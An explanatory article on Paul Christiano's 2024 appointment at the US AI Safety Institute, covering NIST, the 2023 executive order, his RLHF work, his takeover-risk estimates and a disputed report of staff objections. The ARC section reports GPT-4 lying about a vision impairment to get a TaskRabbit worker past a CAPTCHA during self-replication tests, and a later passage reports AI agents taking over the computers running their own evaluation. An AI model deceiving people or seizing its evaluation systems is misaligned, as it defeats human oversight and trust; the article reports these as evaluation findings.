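# Paul Christiano's 2024 appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute

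## What were NIST and its AI Safety Institute in early 2024?

In April 2024, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named the computer scientist Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was less than six months old and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems aligned with human interests. A month before the announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, had reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Much of the dispute concerned the kind of agency NIST is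 and the work President Joe Biden had assigned it the previous autumn.

### The national measurement institute

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. It is not a regulator. The engineers' association IEEE notes in its overview *NIST* that the agency does not enforce mandatory standards on industry.

NIST's oldest task is to keep the country's reference units, such as the kilogram and the metre, and to help others measure against them. NIST's *What Is a National Measurement Institute?* gives mammography as an example. A clinic wants the smallest dose of radiation that yields a usable image, so it needs to know what dose its machine delivers. Nearly 9,000 American mammography facilities can trace that dose back to a radiation physics laboratory at NIST in Gaithersburg, Maryland, through a series of comparisons between instruments, called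 calibrations. A result is "traceable" when a documented and unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to the reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty of the result. NIST cautions in its traceability policy that a traceable measurement may still be too uncertain for its intended use.

NIST staff also help write documentary standards, which are agreed written procedures for technical work. Specialists draft them, a professional body usually approves them, and companies decide whether to follow them. The Cybersecurity Framework is the best known of NIST's own documents. NIST depends on its reputation because firms are free to ignore its advice and will follow it only if they think the work is careful and the authors are neutral. This helps explain why a dispute about one official's outlook could matter so much there.

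NIST's main work on AI before the institute, the AI Risk Management Framework, followed the same pattern. Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) explains, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST spent 18 months on it and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The first part covers how to think about AI risks and what makes a system trustworthy. The second sets out four functions: "govern" (give people responsibility for the risks), "map" (find out what the risks are in a given setting), "measure" (assess and track them) and "manage" (decide which to treat first, and act). The framework contains no test that a model passes or fails. The settings in which NIST expected harm included existing uses of AI such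 as online chatbots and decisions on jobs and loans.

### The executive order and the new institute

Biden gave the agency a different sort of task on 30 October 2023, when he signed an executive order on AI. (VentureBeat dates the order to November; the government printed it on 1 November.) *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers immigration, civil rights and competition as well as safety. The order is now defunct, as the policy database AGORA records, but in early 2024 its deadlines set NIST's schedule.

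| Deadline | Task under the order |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 (90 days) | Commerce requires developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | NIST begins work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids |
| 26 June 2024 (240 days) | Commerce reports on ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated content |
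| 26 July 2024 (270 days) | NIST issues guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, adapts its risk framework to generative AI, and launches an initiative on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities |

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. The order focused red-teaming on "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training), that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks included making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities on a scale that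 permits powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception. Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

NIST shared this field with other agencies. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models can produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make such weapons. NIST was to write the general guidance on testing, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples of where AI could cause harm. NIST had no regulatory powers and the tests remained guidance, but that guidance had unusual force for a NIST document. Under the Defense Production Act, a law on national defence supplies, Commerce was to make companies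 report how their models performed in red-team tests based on it.

The safety section of the order does not mention an AI Safety Institute, although press reports and members of Congress have often traced the institute's creation to it. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced plans for the institute two days after the order, on 1 November, while Raimondo was in Britain with Vice President Kamala Harris for an international summit on AI safety. The institute, which has since been renamed, would support the department's duties under the order, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and would cooperate with a similar body that the British government was setting up. At the institute's first public workshop, on 17 November, NIST (2023) proposed a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups to help build "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI". By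 calling the science new, NIST acknowledged that there was not yet an established way to measure the dangers of an AI model, as there was for the radiation dose of a mammogram.

### Alignment, evaluation and effective altruism

Two branches of technical research are relevant to that gap. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers shape a model by rewarding its outputs, and good outputs in training do not prove that the model will behave as intended in new situations. Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, did theoretical alignment research.

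A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, regardless of what anyone intends it to do. An evaluator might choose a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, divide it into steps with clear criteria for success, and record how many the model completes. The result alone is little evidence of whether the model would attempt the task unprompted. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, which announced additions to the institute's leadership in April 2024, referred to evaluations of this type, for "capabilities of national security concern".

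Effective altruism is a social and philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how they can benefit others most, then direct their donations and careers accordingly. Many of its early causes were cheap and easy to measure. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) mentions mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and malaria medicine. Some members "earn to give", taking highly paid work so that they can donate more. Longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill popularised, is the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight in present decisions. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction could be worth more than large benefits to the living. Many of them count advanced AI among the most likely causes of extinction. The two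 philosophies overlap, but some effective altruists care mainly about malaria, and a researcher can worry about AI without accepting either philosophy.

Both words had a bad reputation in Washington by the time the institute opened. The movement's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to give away 99% of the wealth it made him. FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022, and billions of dollars he had promised to good causes disappeared (Fortune, 2022). Lobbying groups and political action committees had expected a share of the money; according to Schleifer (2022), in *The S.B.F. Pandemic*, Bankman-Fried had once said he could spend $1 billion on the 2024 election. He was convicted of fraud in the same week that Biden issued his order. The conviction led McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, to ask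 whether the philosophy could survive. Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but they made people more suspicious of the motives of others who gave money in the movement's name.

The largest of those remaining donors in AI policy was Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, financed. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy's money paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. One of the fellows worked at the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, another leading AI developer.

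Critics in the article objected to both the money and the priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy, and that licensing advanced AI would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the concern with catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how anyone had estimated its likelihood.

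In response to Politico's criticism, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich developers most. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) overstated the evidence by saying that the influence was wielded "covertly", because Politico had taken much of its information from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites. Still, David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, told Politico that the arrangement seemed designed to obscure where the fellows' money came from. Raji's complaint about neglected present harms and Venkatasubramanian's question about evidence both came up again at NIST.

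### The congressional letter of December 2023

The dispute came to involve NIST because of a research grant. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plans to pay outside groups for safety research. The signatories were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, who led two of its subcommittees. They asked for a briefing and an open process for awarding the money.

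They were concerned about NIST's funding plans. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, told Politico that on 2 November, the day after the institute's announcement, NIST personnel had told committee staff they meant to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention these plans at its workshop on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

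The members also criticised the research itself. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), published by the Office of Valerie Foushee, contains extracts in which they describe AI safety findings as "often self-referential" and lacking the improvement that comes from expert criticism. They added that researchers in the field disagreed even about its scope and definitions. Developing good test suites for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", they said, and the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". This warning was hard to reconcile with Biden's timetable. Within 270 days, the order required only an initiative to create benchmarks, but it also required guidelines for red-teaming, so NIST had to give advice on testing before the years of groundwork the members described could take place.

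The letter does not name the intended recipients. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) identified one as RAND, a large policy research organisation, citing two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company. The letter's footnotes give this some support, because the members cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST would not confirm the name. Its spokesperson said that the agency was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". A named official is the source for the claim that NIST planned a grant without competition. The evidence that RAND was a recipient is weaker, and none of this evidence shows that NIST ever paid the money.

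RAND was a sensitive choice. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $15 million in 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was prominent in effective altruism. RAND's senior staff had also contributed extensively to the executive order, so a grant would have paid RAND to help carry out a policy its own people had helped write. RAND's spokesperson had told Politico in October that strict rules kept funders from influencing its conclusions. The anonymous policy specialist made a more technical objection, closer to NIST's own way of working, that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks and so did not practise measurement science. The specialist worked for a company with a stake in how the government would test AI, so the remark calls for some caution, but the members of Congress had made a similar complaint under their own names.

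The signatories objected to how NIST chose its partners and judged their research, not to the institute itself. On 22 February 2024, Stevens and Obernolte led a letter asking the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish the institute, as the Office of Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024) announced, and Lofgren joined them.

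### The first leaders

By then Raimondo had named the institute's first two leaders, Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The law firm Husch Blackwell dates the appointments to 7 February 2024. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still described the institute as a body that the government "will" establish at NIST, three months after the first announcement.

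Kelly came from the White House, where she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy. She had trained as a lawyer at Yale and helped shape the domestic parts of the executive order, including those on competition, privacy and worker protection. As director, she was to manage the institute and coordinate its work with the rest of the government. Tabassi, a senior research scientist at NIST, had led the development of the AI Risk Management Framework. She took charge of the main technical programmes, including research, guidance and evaluations of advanced language models.

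Between them, the pair had political access and long experience with NIST's methods. Neither of their official biographies lists a job at a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The February announcement did not include a head of AI safety.

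## Who was Paul Christiano, and what post was he given?

Raimondo filled that gap on 16 April 2024 with Christiano, who had spent most of his career on alignment. He studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then began a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. There he worked on learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can learn from data. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, co-wrote a paper on AI safety that Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes as influential. Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. He left in 2021.

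### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Christiano's best-known work at OpenAI was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Someone has to supply the rule that produces the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and his co-authors had the system learn the rule from people's choices instead.

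The method starts with a person comparing two outputs and picking the better one. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For a chatbot, they are two answers to the same request. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score a single one.

A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives every output a score, r, and turns the scores of two outputs, A and B, into a probability:

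P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here "exp" is the exponential function. The predicted probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and about 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The trained model can then score outputs that no person has looked at.

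In the last step of training, the main model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. People can continue comparing new outputs during this step, which keeps the reward model up to date as the main model's behaviour changes. The 2017 paper puts the human labour for 5,000 comparisons at about five hours, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

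The method's weakness is that the reward model only estimates what people want, and the main model is trained to score well on that estimate. If people tend to choose confident answers over correct ones, training will reward confidence. The main model may also find outputs that the reward model scores highly but no person would like. Christiano has never presented RLHF as a full solution. In October 2026 he told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit and other media that it was "extremely difficult to scale" and would probably break down at some point.

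RLHF was also worth a great deal of money. At the same press session, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, said it had made the public release of chatbots possible and given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. When the Department of Commerce announced Christiano's appointment, it called RLHF "a foundational technical AI safety technique." That description is fair but incomplete, since a model that does what its users want is also easier to sell. In *Paul Christiano*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview he gave before joining the government, he discussed whether he regretted inventing the technique.

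Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with "inventing" RLHF in the written introduction to a second interview, but says in the interview itself that he "helped invent" it. "Inventing" slightly overstates his role, because he had co-authors and their bibliography lists earlier research on learning from human preferences.

### The Alignment Research Center and the GPT-4 test

After OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its theorists look for alignment techniques that would still work if today's training methods failed. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures he and Christiano published in November 2026, called this a backup plan. In October 2026, Christiano put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

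ARC also ran a practical project that tested other organisations' models for dangerous capabilities. This was the part of Christiano's earlier work most similar to the government job.

ARC's best-known test was of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave ARC access to early versions of the model and explained why in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Resources such as money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable system might try to acquire them whatever its developers had asked it to do, which OpenAI called power-seeking. ARC tested for one form of this behavior, whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

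*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper that revisits the episode, explains that to succeed completely, GPT-4 would have had to raise money, rent cloud servers and start new copies of its own code. ARC tested it on smaller tasks that such a plan would involve. In the most famous one, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

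ARC nevertheless found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. The model made things up, and its more complex plans tended to go off course.

This was only partly reassuring, because ARC's experiments were preliminary and OpenAI improved the model before releasing it. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both changes were relevant to the limits ARC had found. The TaskRabbit story, on the other hand, can make GPT-4 sound more capable than the evidence shows. *AI Finds A Way* points out that ARC's full account describes heavy human scaffolding, meaning that people supplied much of the structure and help around the model. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie when a task called for one, but poor evidence that it could have thought up and carried out the whole deception alone.

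The project later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate organisation. The Department of Commerce credits Christiano with launching it, but does not say that he ran the GPT-4 test himself. Still, he had set up the kind of arrangement the institute would need, in which outsiders test a frontier model with the developer's permission before its release.

### His estimates of catastrophe

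Much of the press paid more attention to two estimates Christiano gave on a podcast episode, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, released on 24 April 2023. The hosts asked him about the scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks that AI will very probably destroy humanity and expects an extremely fast transformation once advanced AI exists. Christiano called his own view a little less extreme, as TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity* reported, and described a more gradual acceleration. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at "something like" 10% to 20%. He also gave a broader estimate of about "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

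Within days Christiano published a post, *My views on "doom"*. He explained that people were using the word to ask him several different questions, though most people would take it to mean death, and he answered each question separately. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his list. By "powerful AI" he meant AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

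| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takeover | 22% | 15% that AI systems built by humans take over; 7% that those systems do not, but build smarter ones that later do |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% for takeover; the 9% for mass death without a takeover; 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

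The even odds from the podcast correspond most closely to the 46% figure. About 20 of those 46 percentage points involve the death of most people, including 11 in which a takeover is the cause. In the remaining 26 or so, most people are still alive ten years on, but AI systems are in control or humanity has ruined its prospects in some other way, for example by "driving ourselves crazy".

Saying that Christiano sees a 50% chance of AI killing us therefore misstates his view. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* did this in March 2024, when it said he had predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. He had published an estimate of 11% for most humans dying in a takeover, and even that was not an estimate of extinction, because he explained to a reader that "most" meant more than half. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024)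 was closer to what he said on the podcast. It reported a 50% chance that AI development would end in "doom for humanity", but didn't define doom. Christiano is partly responsible for the confusion, since he had used the word himself.

Christiano described his estimates as best guesses with "0.5 significant figures" and wrote that he might say 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another. They were very different from the traceable measurements NIST usually works with. Only the 15% estimate, for the chance that human-built AI takes over, was really related to his job, and he did not recommend that others defer even to that. The estimates assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. He told a reader that he would raise the 15% to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover.

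Christiano's estimate fell within the range given by other people who worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a blog post from the month before the podcast, lists his 10% to 20% alongside other estimates. The average person working in alignment was at about 30%, and Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%. The median machine learning researcher in a survey gave 5% to 10%, and the longtermist philosopher MacAskill gave 3%. The comparison is loose because they had not all answered the same question. Still, it shows that "doomer", a label several outlets gave Christiano, covers people whose estimates differ by a factor of five or more.

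By late 2026 he was far more alarmed. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto, and began by claiming that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private individual trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he again distinguished takeover from death.

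He also said that any percentage would be subjective, because there was no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to draw on. He thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the true probability was much lower, because he did not expect them to choose the fastest path, but he considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. In his introduction, Wiblin stated the condition more loosely, putting the risk at "perhaps as high as 50%" if people do not take significant additional precautions.

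Christiano's coin flip does not allow for efforts to prevent a takeover. It is more fairly compared with the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no such effort, and the two are about the same. The 22% he also gave that year allowed for prevention efforts, so the gap between it and the coin flip doesn't show that his estimate had more than doubled. He gave no overall figure in the lectures, although his language suggests that it would have been higher than 22%.

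The clearest change is that he expects the danger sooner. In his earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. On 16 November 2026, he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything. He described the risk of a takeover in the same year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which Constantin (2026) reported under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

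Two developments in 2026 had particularly impressed him. The first was a surge of new mathematical results produced by AI systems in October. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that he asked in his second lecture what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning research. The second was an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thought it had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. Both events happened after Raimondo appointed him, so the views he brought to NIST in 2024 have to be judged from his 2023 estimates rather than his 2026 statements.

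### The announcement of 16 April 2024

The Department of Commerce said Christiano would design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly capability evaluations in areas that matter to national security. He would also contribute guidance on conducting these evaluations and on implementing measures to make frontier models safer and more secure. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), repeats these duties almost word for word. Neither description includes alignment research, estimates of the chance of extinction, or any power over companies.

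Some coverage overstated his role. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* put him in charge of the whole institute, although the Ars Technica article it quoted correctly called him head of AI safety. Kelly was still the director, as the department stated in the same announcement. Ars Technica also wrote that he would "implement" risk mitigations, when his task was to contribute guidance on implementing them. As late as November 2026, Patel introduced him as the former head of the institute, although the written introduction to the same interview has the right title.

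Christiano's authority under Kelly is less clear. Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was already responsible for evaluations, and the department did not explain how she and Christiano would divide the work.

Raimondo named four other people on the same day:

- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, was a lawyer and an experienced manager in government. She came from the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, where she had managed internal operations for 300 staff and worked on the response to COVID-19.
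- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, had trained as an anthropologist and directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He had spent more than a decade in government, including at the research agencies of the Defense Department and the intelligence services.
- Rob Reich, senior advisor, was a political scientist at Stanford University and associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI. He took leave from Stanford to lead the institute's work with civil society groups.
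- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had been deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office. He had previously worked at NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework.

Christiano was the only one of the five with a record of testing frontier models, and the only one whose official biography included a job at a company that builds them. The biography did not mention that he had been a trustee at Anthropic. The unit had to evaluate the most advanced models within months, so his technical background was an obvious qualification and is the most likely reason he was chosen.

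The officials did not give a reason specific to Christiano. Raimondo said that the government needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" to reduce the risks of AI and use its benefits, and that all five appointees were the best in their fields. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said that they would help to "establish the measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI and that each brought unique experience. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, mentioned bringing in experts from civil society, technology and science. Most government appointments come with statements like these, so they are weak evidence of how the department compared candidates. Raimondo and Locascio did not describe the selection process, and they did not respond in the announcement to VentureBeat's report from the previous month.

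## What did NIST staff reportedly object to, and how good is the evidence?

VentureBeat had published that story on 7 March 2024, 40 days before the announcement. The reporter, Sharon Goldman, wrote that NIST faced "an internal crisis", and the headline called it a revolt. She made four claims, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Goldman's attribution |
|---|---|
| Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment | "At least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who asked to remain anonymous |
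| The choice came directly from Raimondo | None; Goldman wrote only that it "was said to" come from her |
| Christiano had gone through the hiring process in a rush, and nobody knew until that day | One of the anonymous sources |
| Employees feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity | None; Goldman quoted no employee |

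VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment and promised to add any replies, but the current version of the story has none. The story does not list Locascio, who ran NIST, among the people VentureBeat approached, although it was about her employees.

Goldman quoted only one person by name on the appointment, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. He did not work at NIST or claim to have heard any threats. He told her that he understood "the apprehension NIST scientists would be having" about a new programme to test for hypothetical risks. He said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if certain appointments made the agency's best scientists quit. On X, he wrote that the threats would be serious "if true". His remarks show that an informed outsider found the story believable, but they do not confirm it.

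VentureBeat seems to have revised the story after publishing it. A copy on another website, *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, appears to preserve an earlier text, in which Kaushik expresses only concern. In the current text he also defends quick hiring and calls Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work in Biden's order, including that on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The other website may have cut these passages itself, but the two texts also use different wording to explain NIST's place in the Commerce Department, which looks more like editing at VentureBeat. If the copy is faithful, the first readers did not see this praise from the story's only named source. The revisions added no evidence that anyone had threatened to resign.

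### The threats to resign

Goldman did not identify her sources as NIST employees or say how many people had made threats, what their jobs were, or what form the threats took. "Direct knowledge" could describe a scientist who had threatened to quit, a manager who had received the threat, or an official elsewhere in the government who had seen an email about it. The two sources also may not have learned of the threats independently, and if both had heard about them from the same colleague, the second would add little evidence.

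Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site for the movement, argued about these gaps. One commenter saw nothing in the article to support the headline and did not think the sources worked at NIST. Another replied that a threat to resign is quite concrete, that "revolt" was not much of an exaggeration, and that the story was more likely than not to be broadly correct. The same commenter later added that it would be "clearly misleading" if only one or two people had made threats. Someone else said the two sources might be two unhappy employees talking about themselves.

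They also disagreed about what the vague description of the sources implied. Some argued that a reporter with NIST employees as sources would have said so to make the story stronger. Others thought an employee might have insisted on vagueness to make the leak harder to trace. Reporters often negotiate such descriptions with their sources, so the wording is weak evidence either way. The commenters had an obvious reason to doubt a story that embarrassed their movement, but they were right that it gave no number.

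NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so two scientists threatening to resign would be about one in 1,700. They could still have mattered a great deal if they worked at the institute, which was small and had few people with experience of testing AI. But the words "crisis" and "revolt" suggest a large group, and Goldman offered no evidence of one.

One of Goldman's sources said nobody had known about the hiring until that day. If that is right, staff heard the news, became angry and threatened to resign within about a day, and the story came out before anyone had much time to act or calm down. The threats may have been sincere, but threats made that quickly are weak evidence of what staff would do a month later.

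After the April announcement, the technology news site Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who were thinking of leaving and found none. It could not establish whether anyone had resigned, because the Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing. Since then, no NIST employee has publicly objected to the appointment under their own name, and there is no public record of a resignation over it. Neither NIST nor the department has publicly confirmed or denied the reported threats to resign.

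The lack of a named objector means little, because government scientists gain little from publicly attacking a choice by their department's secretary, and people who leave a job often keep their reasons private. No resignations are known, which is better evidence against a large revolt, since several prominent scientists could hardly have left unnoticed while reporters and congressional committees were watching the institute. It is much weaker evidence against a few private threats to resign, because people who make such threats usually hope to change a decision, and many stay when they fail.

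Later job losses at NIST do not help settle the matter. In February 2025 Fortune reported, citing Axios and Bloomberg, that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the agency's staff. That was almost a year after VentureBeat's story and under a different president, so connecting an AI specialist's 2025 departure with Christiano would require other evidence.

Christiano does not seem to have responded to the story publicly either. Ars Technica could not immediately reach him. In *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post about rejoining the Alignment Research Center, he says he still works one day a week at the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He does not mention the reported threats, which is not surprising in a post about his research plans. His continued job at the institute suggests that its leaders valued his work, but it doesn't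 show what his colleagues thought of him in March 2024.

More likely than not, at least a few people at NIST were angry enough to talk about quitting, but the evidence for anything larger is poor. Two sources told a reporter that staff were talking about quitting, and the complaint they described was plausible at an agency that depends on its reputation for neutrality. Members of Congress had already criticised AI safety research in a signed letter to NIST the previous December.

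### Raimondo's role and the speed of hiring

The claim about Raimondo is partly true. The US Department of Commerce said she had named Christiano and the institute's other leaders, but a secretary normally announces such appointments regardless of who made the choice. VentureBeat had gone further, reporting that the choice came "directly" from her, which suggests that she had imposed him on NIST. No public evidence confirms this.

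The current version of VentureBeat's story describes the job as "non-political", which makes the claim about Raimondo more serious. An American administration chooses its political appointees, but agencies normally hire other staff on merit, through their own procedures. If Raimondo had told NIST whom to hire for a non-political job, its staff would have had a fair complaint even if they thought highly of the candidate. Goldman did not report whether NIST had advertised the job, who had interviewed Christiano, or whether there were other candidates. Without those facts, nobody outside the government can tell whether Raimondo bypassed the usual process or approved its result.

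The charge of haste has the least support, since it came from only one source. Kaushik responded on X that fast hiring should be "celebrated not frowned upon" and that the executive order's "aggressive timelines" required it. The dates support him. NIST had 141 days left before its July deadline for the work on red-teaming and benchmarks when VentureBeat published its story, and 101 when Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment. While it was recruiting, the institute had no head of AI safety to design its tests.

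He replied only to the complaint about speed, but the source had also complained that nobody knew about the hiring. The order's deadlines did not prevent Commerce from telling NIST's AI staff who was about to join them. Employers often keep a candidate's name confidential until they have made an offer, so secrecy alone is not evidence of anything improper. VentureBeat did not report when the process began, so its speed is hard to judge. The department then took almost six more weeks to announce the appointment.

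Some NIST staff may also have had a grievance about money. On the day of VentureBeat's story, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute. According to an early 2024 article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, NIST had an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion and was "known to be underfunded", and it was unclear where the money for the institute would come from. In an online discussion of the April announcement, one commenter suspected that the anger at NIST had less to do with Christiano than with budget cuts, and claimed, without giving evidence, that the agency had suspended valuable projects to pay for the institute. If that was true, some staff may have resented the institute before they had heard of Christiano.

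### The fear about objectivity

VentureBeat did not explain how Christiano's associations might damage the institute's objectivity. Staff might have feared that he would test for the wrong dangers, exaggerate the results, or favour people and companies he knew. Those fears call for different remedies. Having other scientists review the tests can guard against exaggerated results, but it does not help much if the agency has chosen the wrong tests.

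Goldman followed the claim with a passage on effective altruism in general. She wrote that many people say it has turned into a "cult-like group", and she added the familiar complaint that it neglects present harms. The passage repeats, almost word for word, a column that VentureBeat published in December 2023, before Christiano's appointment was news. It is therefore evidence of how VentureBeat saw the movement, not of opinion inside NIST, though a reader could easily mistake it for the views of NIST staff.

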